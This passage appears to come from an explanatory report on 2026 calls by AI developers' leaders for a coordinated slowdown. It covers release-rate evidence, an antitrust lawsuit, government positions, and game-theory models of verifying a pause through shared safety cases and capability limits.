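By September, the leaders of several companies were asking for a collective slowdown. Kahn (2026) reported on 8 September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry would slow down. Dario Amodei published his essay four days later, and Altman and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, supported it.

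The duel shows why rivals might want such an agreement. If both players agreed not to fire until they reached the target, neither would miss and each could expect half the prize, compared with 0.41 of it in equilibrium. But a player who broke the agreement and fired slightly early would almost always win, so each would need to see whether the other was keeping to it. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's models, quick detection helps firms stop or slow down together.

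The calls had no visible effect on releases that autumn. In the 79 days from Amodei's essay to the end of November, the five main developers released five flagships, or one every 16 days, the same rate as over the previous 13 months. Musk's company released Grok 4.7 nine days after the essay. Developers had probably trained some of these models already, so an agreement to slow training might not affect release dates until later.

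On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The steady pace of releases is some evidence against an effective agreement, but does not rule one out.

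Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The companies could not count on the government to impose a slowdown either. Condon reported that President Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. Anthropic's policy is based on the opposite reasoning, that a significant lead allows a developer to delay.

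OpenAI wanted its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to lead to collective action by developers and government help with monitoring and coordination. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and he supported independent auditors and shared standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue.

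On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

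The plan includes a way for rivals to compare their progress. OpenAI published changes over time in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed using it with other tests to judge when a model reaches a limit. If every developer did the same, they could check whether rivals were keeping an agreement. But in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of a patent race, visible progress makes firms reveal their work sooner, so published scores could also make developers hurry if the agreement were weak.

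*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Until developers settle both, they cannot tell whether a rival that keeps training has broken the agreement.
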